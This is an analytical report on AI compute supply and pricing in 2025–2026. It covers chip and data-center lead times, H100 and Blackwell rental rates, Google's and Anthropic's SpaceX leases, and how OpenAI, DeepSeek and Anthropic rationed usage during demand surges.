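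Patel also estimated that a gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, takes about 55,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips) for the most advanced processors, 6,000 for other processors, and 170,000 for memory. A 5-gigawatt lab that needed 200 more megawatts to serve a 10% rise in customer usage would therefore need about 11,000 of the advanced wafers and 34,000 memory wafers. Smartphone and PC makers used to take most of the industry's output, so factories could shift some capacity from them to AI, but Patel thinks there is little left to shift.

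More factories would help, but each takes two to three years to build. They also need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers with ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced kind, and it can make about 70 a year. Patel calculates that producing a gigawatt of Rubin chips a year uses the full capacity of about three and a half of these machines.

Data centers take less time to build than chip factories. Patel says construction takes under a year, and that Amazon has done it in as little as eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it takes "a year or two" to build out and reserve data centers. The longer figure is more useful to a lab, which also has to choose a site and arrange the deal. CoreWeave's first Asian capacity, 360 megawatts in Indonesia, was about 18 months from starting to come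 online when the company described it in August 2026.

Observers disagree about whether electricity or buildings cause more of the delay. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that there was "plenty of power right now" and that the hard part was the "powered shell". Constellation Research's *CoreWeave's great AI infrastructure race* describes this as a building with a finished exterior and electricity supply but an unfinished interior. A year later, Global Data Center Hub wrote that power was still the bottleneck.

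The shortages of power and of finished data centers may be much the same problem, because a power station with spare output doesn't help a lab until a finished building is connected to it. CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of power in August 2026, but only 1.5 gigawatts were in use at the end of June. New generating equipment also has a long wait. Patel said Google was already paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

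### Does extra compute take one to two months?

The estimate of one to two months has no obvious published source, so the best way to judge it is to compare it with deals and forecasts that have dates.

| Capacity | Date of deal or report | When it arrives | Time from that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, for Anthropic | May 2026 | By the end of June 2026 | One to two months |
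| About 110,000 SpaceX GPUs, for Google | June 2026 | By October 2026 | About four months |
| New Blackwell GPUs, for a buyer without a reservation | April 2026 | August or September 2026 at the earliest | Four to five months or more |
| 5 gigawatts of Google TPUs, for Anthropic | April 2026 | From 2027 | Eight months or more |
| CoreWeave's Indonesian site | August 2026 | From early 2028 | About 18 months |

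The Colossus lease is the best case for the estimate. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Anthropic said on May 6 it would have more than 300 megawatts, or over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, "within the month". The SpaceX filing quoted by Willison describes capacity building up through May and June at a reduced fee. *Anthropic is paying SpaceX $15 billion per year* reports that the June portion included newer GPUs at Colossus 2, which Anthropic's Tom Brown said the company would add throughout the month.

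Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits even sooner, on the day it announced the lease. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the increase to both the new lease and other recent deals, so some of the capacity must have come from the other deals.

Colossus 1 was unusually easy to take over. The GPUs were already running, their owner was willing to give up the whole site, and Anthropic already had software for Nvidia chips. The one to two months are also counted from the announcement, so they exclude the time Anthropic spent finding the site and negotiating. Anthropic hasn't said how long that took, but if it took a month, the full acquisition lag was two to three months. The lead times for the other deals in the table also exclude this stage.

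Google's deal with SpaceX took about twice as long for half as many GPUs. According to the filing quoted in Robonomics' *SpaceX*, Google signed on June 5 and pays a reduced fee while capacity grows, then the full $920 million a month from October. Poor credit or inexperience with Nvidia chips probably doesn't explain the difference, since Google has excellent credit and has used Nvidia chips extensively. SpaceX may still have been installing some of the machines or using them itself. Google could also use part of the capacity well before October, so the four months from signing to full payment are an upper estimate of the time to its first useful work.

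The estimate was much less accurate for the general market that spring. SemiAnalysis reported in April that new clusters of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's main current generation, would not be ready until June or July, and that buyers were already taking most of them. Everything due before August or September was already booked, so a lab that started looking in April would have had to wait at least four or five months for new GPUs, even if installation took only a few weeks.

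The lab could have tried to outbid existing tenants for older H100s as their contracts ended. Patel said that some labs were doing this. But so few GPUs come off contract each month that this would have added a modest amount of capacity at best, and the lab would have been bidding against others that also needed more GPUs.

Very large orders take much longer than one to two months. Anthropic's April deal with Google and Broadcom covers 5 gigawatts of TPUs, starting in 2027. CoreWeave said in May that its new customer commitments would mostly count towards its 2027 targets (*CRWV Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

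Large orders can still include some early capacity. Anthropic signed a deal for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips in the same month as the TPU deal. A few weeks later, Rao said that a lot of this compute was already arriving and that more would come through the rest of 2026 and into 2027. Amazon was already a supplier to Anthropic and aimed to have 1 gigawatt online by the end of 2026. Neither company has said how much of the early capacity Amazon had been preparing before the deal.

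Published cases probably make the market look faster than it is, because a lab has much more reason to announce that it found 220,000 GPUs than that it gave up on finding 20,000 after three months.

Once a lab and a cluster's owner are close to a deal, one to two months is a reasonable estimate if the cluster is already running, the owner wants to rent it out soon, and the lab's software works on its chips. For a lab that has only just decided it needs more compute, two to three months seems safer even under those conditions. During a shortage like the one in early 2026, a lab should expect to wait at least four or five months for a substantial number of new GPUs, unless it finds another cluster like Colossus that is already running and available to rent.

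Conditions had eased by late November 2026, when some providers were struggling to rent out new servers. A lab that wanted a few thousand GPUs could then plausibly have had them running within two months if the unrented servers were already installed in a building with power.

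## What buying at short notice costs

A lab that cannot wait for new chips usually has to outbid someone else for GPUs that are already running. In 2026, outbidding added about a quarter to the price of H100s that were a few years old and at least doubled the price of a large cluster of new chips.

### Outbidding the current tenant

Many of the H100 contracts signed between 2023 and 2025 ran for only six months to three years. When one ends, the provider can renew it or rent the machines to whoever offers the most. Dylan Patel said in March 2026 that some AI labs had signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour.

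Suppose a startup's contract for 1,000 H100s at $1.90 per GPU-hour is about to end. The startup offers $2.00 for another year, which would bring the provider $17.5 million. A lab offers $2.40 for three years, or $63 million, and the provider can borrow against the longer contract. To keep its GPUs, the startup would have to earn more than $2.40 from each GPU-hour and promise to pay for longer than its funding may last.

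SemiAnalysis found that some customers kept their H100s by renewing at exactly the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier, even though Nvidia had since released much faster chips.

### What an H100 hour costs the provider

Patel's firm estimates the cost of a GPU-hour by adding up what the provider spends on the chip, server, network, data center, spare parts, technicians and borrowing, and spreading the total over the hardware's working life. For an H100 that lasts five years in a large cluster, Patel puts the cost at about $1.40 an hour. The table compares that with the early and late contract prices.

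| Contract | Price per hour | Profit per hour | Markup on cost | Margin on price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, lower price | $1.90 | $0.50 | 36% | 26% |
| Early, higher price | $2.00 | $0.60 | 43% | 30% |
| Late | $2.40 | $1.00 | 71% | 42% |

The profit on the $1.90 contract is roughly 35% of the cost. Patel calls this the margin, but companies usually report margin as a share of the price, which would make it 26%.

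In Patel's example, late buyers pay 20 to 26% more than early ones. For 10,000 GPUs, paying $2.40 per GPU-hour instead of $1.90 adds $44 million a year. Some of that premium may be for a shorter commitment, since the early contracts ran for five years.

The late price is well above what many people expected an old H100 to rent for. Patel described an argument that its price would fall from $2 an hour in 2024 to $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, as newer chips did the same work more cheaply. A provider that charged $1.90 for two years, $1.00 for the third and $0.70 for the last two would average $1.24 and lose money. If it instead rented out the GPU at $2.40 for the last three years, it would average $2.20.

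Patel thinks prices held up because there are too few new chips to set the price of the old ones. Better models also make old chips more useful. An H100 produces more tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) running GPT-5.4 than running GPT-4, and customers will pay more for them.

### Longer terms, prepayment and other ways to pay

The hourly rate leaves out much of a late buyer's costs, and the largest of these is often the commitment to a longer contract than the buyer needs. If a lab needs GPUs for six months but has to sign a two-year contract at $2.40 per GPU-hour, and the GPUs sit idle for the other 18 months, each hour it needed costs $9.60. If it can find work worth $1.20 per GPU-hour for those 18 months, the figure drops to $6.00, still two and a half times the contract rate.

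Prepayment costs less than it seems to. A lab that pays for a year in advance pays six months early on average. At 10% interest, that adds about 5%, or 12 cents on a rate of $2.35. A 25% prepayment on a five-year contract adds roughly 6%, because the provider holds the money for much longer. The lab could also lose its prepayment if the provider goes bankrupt.

A lab can avoid renting compute by letting a cloud company run its model and keep part of the revenue. Suppose the model earns $50 million a year from each megawatt. A cloud company that keeps 30% gets $15 million, about the top of the normal price range for compute, and one that keeps 50% gets $25 million. This arrangement is expensive for the lab when the model sells well, but the lab owes nothing for idle GPUs if customers leave.

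In a March interview with Dylan Patel, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that late buyers pay a markup of about 50%, either through revenue sharing or last-minute rentals. Dylan Patel agreed that there was a trade-off but didn't confirm the number.

Late buyers may also have to accept a less reliable provider. According to Dylan Patel, Anthropic had mostly used Google and Amazon, but had to consider companies it would previously have turned down because its early commitments were cautious. OpenAI had already signed with a SoftBank energy company that had never built a data center. If breakdowns make a cluster unusable 10% of the time and the provider gives no refund, an hourly rate of $2.40 works out to $2.67 per working hour.

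### Rental prices from October 2025 to autumn 2026

The price of a one-year H100 contract was at its lowest in October 2025. SemiAnalysis put it at $1.70 an hour then and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of 38%. These are the midpoints of fairly wide ranges, because buyers negotiate different prices.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two autumn prices for the H100, one from completed neocloud rentals and one from 36 advertisements. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives prices for two newer Nvidia chips, the B200 and B300, but these are "implied" and so are weaker evidence than signed contracts.

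| Chip | Kind of price | Date | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contract | October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 |
| H100 | One-year contract | January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 |
| H100 | One-year contract | February 2026 | 1.80–2.35 |
| H100 | One-year contract | March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 |
| H100 | One-year contract | April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 |
| H100 | Neocloud transactions | Mid-October 2026 | 2.74 |
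| H100 | Median advertised price | Mid-October 2026 | 3.53 |
| B200 | Implied price | November 28, 2026 | 9.52 |
| B300 | Implied price | November 28, 2026 | 10.85 |

Most of the spring increase came within two months. The midpoint was below $1.80 in January, so a lab that signed for 10,000 H100s that month paid about $50 million less for the year than one that signed in March.

Even after this increase, H100s were cheaper to rent than in early 2024, when the chip was much closer to the state of the art. SemiAnalysis gives a range of $2.50 to $3.10 for a one-year contract at that time. Dylan Patel's claim that an H100 is "worth more today than it was three years ago" is therefore about what the chip can earn, not what it costs to rent.

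The October transaction price is 17% above the March midpoint. It may include rentals of other lengths, so the rise in one-year contract prices could be larger or smaller. The advertised price is higher still, but large customers usually negotiate.

In the last full week of November, the price of the B300 fell from about $11.50 to $10.85, while prices for the B200, H100 and H200 all rose. The Information reported falling rental rates at about the same time.

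### What Google pays SpaceX

The best public evidence on the price of a large cluster of new chips is Google's lease from SpaceX. SpaceX disclosed the terms in a supplement to the prospectus for its stock market listing. Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the monthly fee of $920 million covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs along with ordinary processors, memory and other components. With an average of 730 hours in a month, the hourly rate is:

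**$920 million ÷ 110,000 GPUs ÷ 730 hours = about $11.46 per GPU-hour**

The full fee runs for 33 months, from October 2026 to June 2029, and comes to $30.4 billion. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the same total, calculated from the filing.

In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) calculates that Google is paying roughly twice the spot price for a mix of GB200s and GB300s, and that spot prices had risen 40% since February. A frontier lab can't easily use the spot market instead.

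The rate would have looked less unusual by late November, when the implied price of a B300 was about the same. The comparison is rough because B300s come in a different type of server and the implied price may not reflect large contracts. Still, in a rising market, a price that is high at signing can match the going rate a few months later.

Part of Google's fee probably pays for the 90-day exit clause, since most clusters of this size require a commitment of four or five years. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google can also cancel if SpaceX fails to provide the chips by September 30. The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute* reports that Google described the lease as "bridge capacity" to meet rising demand for its Gemini Enterprise product. A company that needs GPUs only until its own are ready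 should be willing to pay extra for an early exit.

Anthropic pays the same landlord much less per GPU than Google does, but many of its GPUs are older, so the two leases could well be priced on similar terms. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, according to Fortune (2026), or $5.27 per GPU-hour. It said that Colossus 1 had more than 220,000 GPUs, which leaves about 105,000 that could be newer ones at Colossus 2. If Anthropic pays Google's rate for those, the older GPUs cost it about $2.30 an hour each, close to the March price of a one-year H100 contract. This split is a guess, and Colossus 1 may contain some newer chips too.

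### The most a buyer can afford

A lab can't keep paying more for a GPU than the GPU brings in. Costs and revenue are easiest to compare per megawatt, because newer chips do more work and use more power. Patel says in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, and that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt.

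Based on figures from earlier deals, Colossus 1 uses about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. If that is typical of an H100, an hourly price of $1.90 per GPU is about $12 million per megawatt a year, and $2.40 is about $15 million. The late H100 contracts were therefore at the top of the normal range.

Google's lease costs far more per megawatt. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can power 24,000 GB300s, or 2.1 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, Google's 110,000 GPUs use about 230 megawatts, so Google pays $48 million per megawatt a year. Dylan Patel puts Google's price at about $40 million and the price of Anthropic's lease at $25 million. The two estimates for Google probably differ because they count different amounts of power.

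The same conversion shows why a lab might accept such a price. If a GB300 earns $50 million per megawatt, it brings in about $11.90 an hour. If Anthropic had paid Google's rate, that revenue would have roughly covered the cost of the GPUs but left little for anything else. The usual cost of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt works out to only $2.40 to $3.60 an hour for the same GPU.

Dylan Patel says SpaceX can recover its whole investment in a year at these prices. But in March he estimated that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion to build. Before running costs, recovering that would take 15 months at $40 million per megawatt per year, or two years at Anthropic's $25 million.

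However, a lab can't pay up to $50 million per megawatt for all of its compute. That figure seems to refer to GPUs that serve customers, which Patel estimates are only about 40% of a leading lab's capacity. Averaged over all of the lab's GPUs, revenue would be $20 million per megawatt, and the lab would need investors' money to pay more than that for every GPU. It can afford a much higher price for an extra cluster that only serves customers, provided the cluster earns as much per megawatt as the GPUs already serving them.

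That last condition may not hold, because the average includes customers' most valuable work, and the next megawatt may serve customers who would pay less. This is less of a concern for a lab that is turning customers away than for one that is looking for more.

### Will the richest labs outbid everyone?

The labs with the best models earn several times what ordinary compute costs, so they could outbid most other users. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take about 30% of the world's new AI compute in 2026 and 40 to 50% in 2027. If they continued to triple their capacity every year, they would need 70 to 80% of the new compute in 2028.

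The labs can't take GPUs from other companies at current prices, because many of those companies can also make money at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. Dylan Patel points out that anyone can rent a rack of GB300s, download the Chinese open model Kimi and sell access to it at a profit. To outbid companies like these, the labs would have to offer more than those companies can earn, which he thinks could mean $25 million to $50 million per megawatt. Nvidia and the memory makers would then raise their own prices to get a share of the money.

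Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion from Anthropic's growth. The company's revenue has been growing tenfold a year, while lab compute has been growing only threefold. If both trends continue, each unit of compute has to bring in 3.3 times as much revenue after a year. He estimates that, after paying for compute, Anthropic keeps more than 80% of its revenue from serving Fable, one of its leading models.

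If compute starts at 20% of revenue and its price stays the same, a year of such growth would cut that share to 6% and raise the margin from 80% to 94%. Dwarkesh Patel thinks margins that high are implausible because competitors would charge less. If the margin instead stayed at 80%, the price of compute would rise 3.3-fold. A lab could also use more of its GPUs to serve customers, but that would leave fewer for training the next model.

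His prediction of a tenfold to fifteenfold increase depends on a stronger assumption, that a single H100 could do the work of a human software engineer. He argues that it should then rent for more than $250,000 a year. That is about $28.50 an hour, or ten times the October transaction price.

The engineer example shows what an H100 might be worth to one user, but the rental price could be lower because the winning bidder only has to beat the next-highest offer. If ten H100s were available for every job worth $250,000, nobody would need to pay close to that amount. The prediction therefore requires valuable work to grow faster than the supply of chips.

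Dwarkesh Patel thinks it could, because economists generally find that skilled immigrants don't lower wages in the long run. A reader of his essay replied that AI would soon be held up by work it can't speed up, such as testing a new drug on patients. The reader suggested that the value of an H100 doing an engineer's work could fall from $250,000 a year to $50,000. That would still be $5.70 an hour, about twice the October price.

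High prices normally encourage more production, and Dwarkesh Patel acknowledges that people have often been wrong about scarcity. He cites the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who bet that a group of commodities would become more expensive over the 1980s and lost when they became cheaper. But chip production is harder to expand than mining. Patel breaks the threefold annual growth in compute into three factors that multiply together: 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories, and 1.8 from factory capacity shifting to AI from phones and other devices. That shift can't continue for long, because AI will soon be using most of the advanced capacity. Without it, compute would grow only 1.7-fold a year.

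Open models are a more serious problem for the forecast because they limit what the leading labs can charge. In November 2026, paid use of large AI models rose 79%, but the average price fell 39% and spending rose only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). If Anthropic's prices fell by that much and its GPUs served the same number of tokens, its revenue per megawatt would fall from $50 million to about $30 million, and it could no longer afford Google's rate.

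One month is too short to establish a trend, and some of the fall may come from customers switching to smaller models that are cheaper to run. Running open models also adds to demand for GPUs. Open models could make it harder for labs to outbid other buyers while still keeping the ordinary price of compute high.

The labs' earnings also depend on selling their best models. When Dylan Patel gave his forecast, OpenAI was holding back its Astra model and Anthropic was holding back a successor to Mythos. He argued that delays like these let competitors catch up, which reduces the labs' revenue per megawatt and therefore what they can bid for GPUs. A lab might still pay a high price for GPUs to use an unreleased model in its own research, but he said OpenAI wasn't using Astra widely inside the company either.

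Although Dylan Patel thinks the labs have an advantage, he expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027. Most providers have to agree a price before they can build, and only a few, such as SpaceX and Meta, can wait for a desperate buyer. A lab that commits early may therefore pay about a third more than today's $15 million, while one that needs a large cluster within weeks could pay two or three times as much.

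## How OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic met sudden demand

A lab can restrict customers' usage within hours, but leasing more capacity takes weeks, so renting is rarely its first response to a jump in demand. OpenAI and DeepSeek each handled a surge in early 2025 by rationing usage, without announcing a new lease. Anthropic's shortage in 2026 was bigger and lasted longer, and the company eventually rented a data center from a rival.

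### OpenAI's image generator, March 2025

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT on March 25, 2025, and users flooded it with requests for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "our GPUs are melting". He announced temporary limits on image requests while OpenAI made the system more efficient. Windows Central reports that OpenAI also delayed the launch for free users and promised them three images a day "soon".

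Demand for ChatGPT kept growing, and a million people signed up in one hour on Monday, March 31, according to Morris's *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT* (2025). *Capacity Issues Will Cause OpenAI Product Delays, Says Altman* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) reports that Altman told customers to expect late releases, broken features and slow service. In a post that NDTV reproduces, he also asked anyone with "GPU capacity in 100k chunks" to call.

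One such chunk would have been a quarter of the 400,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2024. Hardly anyone could have spared that many. In *We Do Not Have Enough Compute*, the analyst Max Weinbach (2025) put xAI's entire stock of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs at about 200,000 and Meta's at about 400,000. He added that xAI was moving GPUs from training to inference to serve new users in India. Google was also giving more of its TPUs to its latest Gemini model.

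OpenAI never publicly linked a lease to Altman's appeal. Techzine's *Why ChatGPT’s popularity could crush OpenAI* reports that free users still got the image generator that same week. Much of the capacity seems to have come from inside the company. Altman said in May that the surge had forced OpenAI to do "a lot of unnatural things", including borrowing compute from research and slowing some features, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*.

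OpenAI's free users therefore waited about a week after the first limits. The wait was that short largely because OpenAI took capacity from its researchers and delayed its next products.

### DeepSeek's 19 days without new credit

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had run short of server capacity seven weeks before OpenAI did. It released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On February 6, DeepSeek stopped selling credit for its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. It said it was short of server capacity. Sales resumed 19 days later, on February 25.

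Customers could still use credit they had already bought. The suspension therefore protected their access, but new customers and anyone whose balance ran out couldn't buy credit at any price. OpenAI had instead kept accepting new users and let each person use less.

A day after reopening sales, DeepSeek introduced discounts of up to 75% for use overnight, China time. The discounts suggest it still had too few GPUs at busy times and spare ones at other times.

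DeepSeek didn't say whether it had obtained more GPUs, taken them from research or made its software faster, so the 19 days are poor evidence of how quickly a lab can rent capacity. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, which meant other cloud companies could run the model for the people it turned away, an alternative that OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers lack.

### How far Anthropic's growth exceeded its plan

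Anthropic's shortage came from its main business, and demand didn't fade after a few weeks. At the company's developer conference on May 6, 2026, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but was seeing more like 80-fold. He called this "just crazy" and "too hard to handle", and said it was why the company had had "difficulties with compute".

The 80-fold figure is an annual rate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, explains this in the text, but the headline leaves it out. Deccan Herald words it more carefully, as a pace that could make the company 80 times as big this year. An annual rate converts to a quarterly one like this:

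**growth in one quarter = (growth in one year)^(1/4)**

| | Growth in a year | Growth in a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's plan | 10-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Amodei's figure for the first quarter | 80-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Annualized revenue, from $9 billion to $30 billion | about 120-fold | 3.3-fold |

Usage at the end of March was therefore about 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for. If Anthropic had set aside 600 megawatts for customers by then, roughly 40% of its estimated fleet, it would have needed about 1,000 megawatts. The 400-megawatt shortfall is more than all of Colossus 1. The real gap may have been smaller, because Anthropic was also getting more work out of each GPU.

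### Limits, outages and unhappy developers

By April 2, paying customers were running into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. Anthropic had also lowered its limits during peak hours. In response, OpenAI said it would double its limits.

A usage limit caps how much a customer can do in a given period. Subscribers to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, have an allowance for every five hours and have to wait once they use it up. They pay a flat fee, so heavy users cost Anthropic more without paying more. The limit restrains their use, as a higher price would elsewhere.

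Lower usage limits at peak hours can relieve a shortage without new GPUs, because they push some work into quieter hours. Suppose a lab can serve 100 units of work an hour, and customers want 120 units in each of eight busy hours and 60 in each of the other 16. Daily demand is 1,920 units and daily capacity is 2,400, so the lab only has to move 160 units out of the busy hours.

Moving demand to quiet hours stops working when total demand exceeds the whole day's capacity. If the same customers want 1.7 times as much, demand rises to 3,264 units a day, and the lab has to turn away about a quarter of it however it is spread across the day. A source told Axios that Anthropic schedules its training around peak hours, so customers who move to the night may also be taking GPUs from training.

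Anthropic also moved some customers towards usage-based pricing, which Axios attributes to the same shortage. This pricing gives customers a reason to use less, and those who don't still cover the cost of serving them.

Some developers suspected that Anthropic was saving compute by making Claude Code worse. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, lists unannounced declines in quality, business accounts banned without warning and an experiment that removed Claude Code from some $20-a-month subscriptions. All three would have reduced the load on Anthropic's GPUs, but that doesn't show that saving compute was the reason for them.

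Anthropic, however, attributed the decline in quality to three bugs. It said in late April that they had affected Claude Code since March 4 and that its own tests had missed them. Users had complained in early March, but the company couldn't reproduce the problem. Some of the apparent compute shortage that spring was probably due to faulty software.

Rationing seems to have affected subscribers more than large companies. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who paid by usage. Two of the three limits that Anthropic relaxed in May applied to Claude Code subscriptions, and the third applied to its API.

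Rationing drove some customers away, and people announced on social media that they were canceling. But Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Nobody outside the company can tell how much higher it would have been with enough GPUs.

### The lease of May 6

Anthropic signed two very large deals in April, but most of that capacity was many months away. The SpaceX lease was the one that could provide capacity within weeks.

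| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By April 2 | Customers face outages and lower limits at peak hours |
| Early April | Google and Broadcom agree to supply 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027 |
| Later in April | Amazon agrees to supply up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 by the end of the year |
| May 6 | Anthropic announces the Colossus 1 lease and raises its limits |
| May 20 | SpaceX discloses the monthly fee |
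| May and June | The capacity arrives in stages |
| October 26 | Anthropic discloses a much larger set of SpaceX agreements |

Colossus 1 was due to add more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs within the month. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for most paid plans. It also stopped lowering those limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers and raised the API limits for Opus, its family of large models.

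The announcement gave no price, but SpaceX disclosed one two weeks later because it was preparing to go public. According to the filing that Willison quotes, the fee is $1.25 billion a month, with a reduced rate for May and June, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Payments through May 2029 total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and cover GPUs at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

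### A three-year deal or a 180-day lease?

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described the deal's length differently. On May 28 he called it a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on both sides, and wrote that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares his account with the two companies' filings.

SpaceX's final prospectus, dated June 12, largely reconciles the two accounts by adding that neither side could give notice during the first three months. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk described the lease's minimum length and the filing described its maximum.

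Anthropic had therefore committed to pay far less than the $45 billion headline figure. If it had given notice in August, the earliest it could, it would have left in early November. It would have owed the reduced fees for May and June plus about $5 billion for the next four months, roughly a ninth of the headline figure.

SpaceX had a reason of its own to stress how easily the deal could end. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, had asked why SpaceX wasn't publishing the contracts in full, as a company must if its business depends substantially on them. SpaceX replied on June 1 that its business didn't, since either side could leave and other customers would quickly take the GPUs.

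SpaceX could also take the GPUs back for its own models with three months' notice. Anthropic therefore risked losing a large part of its capacity to a competitor, and three months is barely enough time to replace a cluster of that size even when another is ready to use.

### How the stopgap grew

Anthropic's prospectus of October 26 shows that it went back to SpaceX for more GPU capacity. The two companies signed and amended several agreements between May and October.

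| | Terms in June | Terms in October |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Maximum total | about $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Full capacity expected | end of June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Earliest date for giving notice | August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |

The monthly fee grew two and a half times in five months. Both sides also agreed to wait longer before they can leave, since the 90 days now start later. The first agreement can't end before early April 2027, and the second can't end before late May.

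According to the prospectus, Anthropic buys short-term compute "during periods of high demand" and later replaces it with cheaper long-term capacity. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its total bill for compute and infrastructure, which Cape Fear Advisors put at $9.9 billion.

Buying short-term compute hurt Anthropic's profits. Compute and infrastructure cost 48 cents for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on the short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. If that compute cost 50% more than long-term capacity, the markup Dwarkesh Patel suggested in March, the extra came to about $1.7 billion, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit without it.

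Anthropic may have bought nearly all of its short-term compute from SpaceX. SpaceX earned $5.03 billion in the third quarter from a company it calls "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That figure closely matches Anthropic's spending on short-term compute, though neither company has confirmed that the two are the same money. If they are, one of the world's best-funded labs found only one seller with as much short-term capacity as it needed.

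Anthropic has also signed deals with newer suppliers, but these are less certain. About $213.8 billion of its commitments can still be terminated or depend on conditions such as the supplier finding financing or a building. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. It warned investors that contracted capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

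### How long users waited

The three surges are easiest to compare by counting from the first clear public sign of a shortage.

| | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage visible | March 27, 2025 | February 6, 2025 | By April 2, 2026 |
| Agreement for more GPUs | None linked to the surge | None announced | May 6, at least five weeks later |
| Relief for users | Within about a week | After 19 days | On the day of the agreement |
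| New GPUs fully available | Not known | Not known | End of June, about three months after the shortage became visible |

All three labs rationed access within days. OpenAI also moved GPUs from research within a few weeks, and DeepSeek may have done so too. Only Anthropic is known to have rented a large cluster in response, and that took about three months from visible shortage to full capacity. The true lag was probably a little longer, since Anthropic would have seen the shortage coming before its customers did.

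Anthropic's users got relief on May 6 partly because of its earlier deals. A firm delivery date may also have helped, because a lab that knows it will receive 220,000 GPUs in a few weeks can use some of its research GPUs to serve customers until then.

A week was enough for OpenAI partly because the peak in demand came from a short-lived craze. Reassigning research GPUs works well for a temporary spike, but if demand keeps tripling every quarter, the lab runs out of research to postpone and has to find more chips.

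### Could another lab do the same?

Anthropic's lease depended on an owner having a very large cluster that it didn't much need. Gergely estimates that Colossus 1 made up roughly 45% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's AI division. Few companies could give up that much without harming their own products, but Grok, the division's chatbot, had far fewer business customers than Claude.

Musk said he was comfortable leasing out Colossus 1 because SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, gives a less flattering explanation that appeared in June: SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centers because of network delays and mismatched chips. Both could be true, since difficulty using the site for training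 would be a reason to move training elsewhere.

The same faults matter much less for inference. Colossus 1 mixes H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, which makes it awkward for one huge training job. For inference, each copy of a model can run on servers of a single type. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic planned to use the site mainly to serve Claude subscribers. The cluster could therefore be very valuable to Anthropic even though its owner had found it disappointing.

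The owner also had to be willing to help a competitor. Earlier in the year, Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil", and Anthropic had cut off xAI's developers from Claude in January. Musk said he changed his mind after spending time with Anthropic's staff. The payments must have helped too, because SpaceX was about to sell shares and its AI division was losing a lot of money. Gergely also suggests that Musk, who was suing OpenAI, liked the idea of strengthening its main rival.

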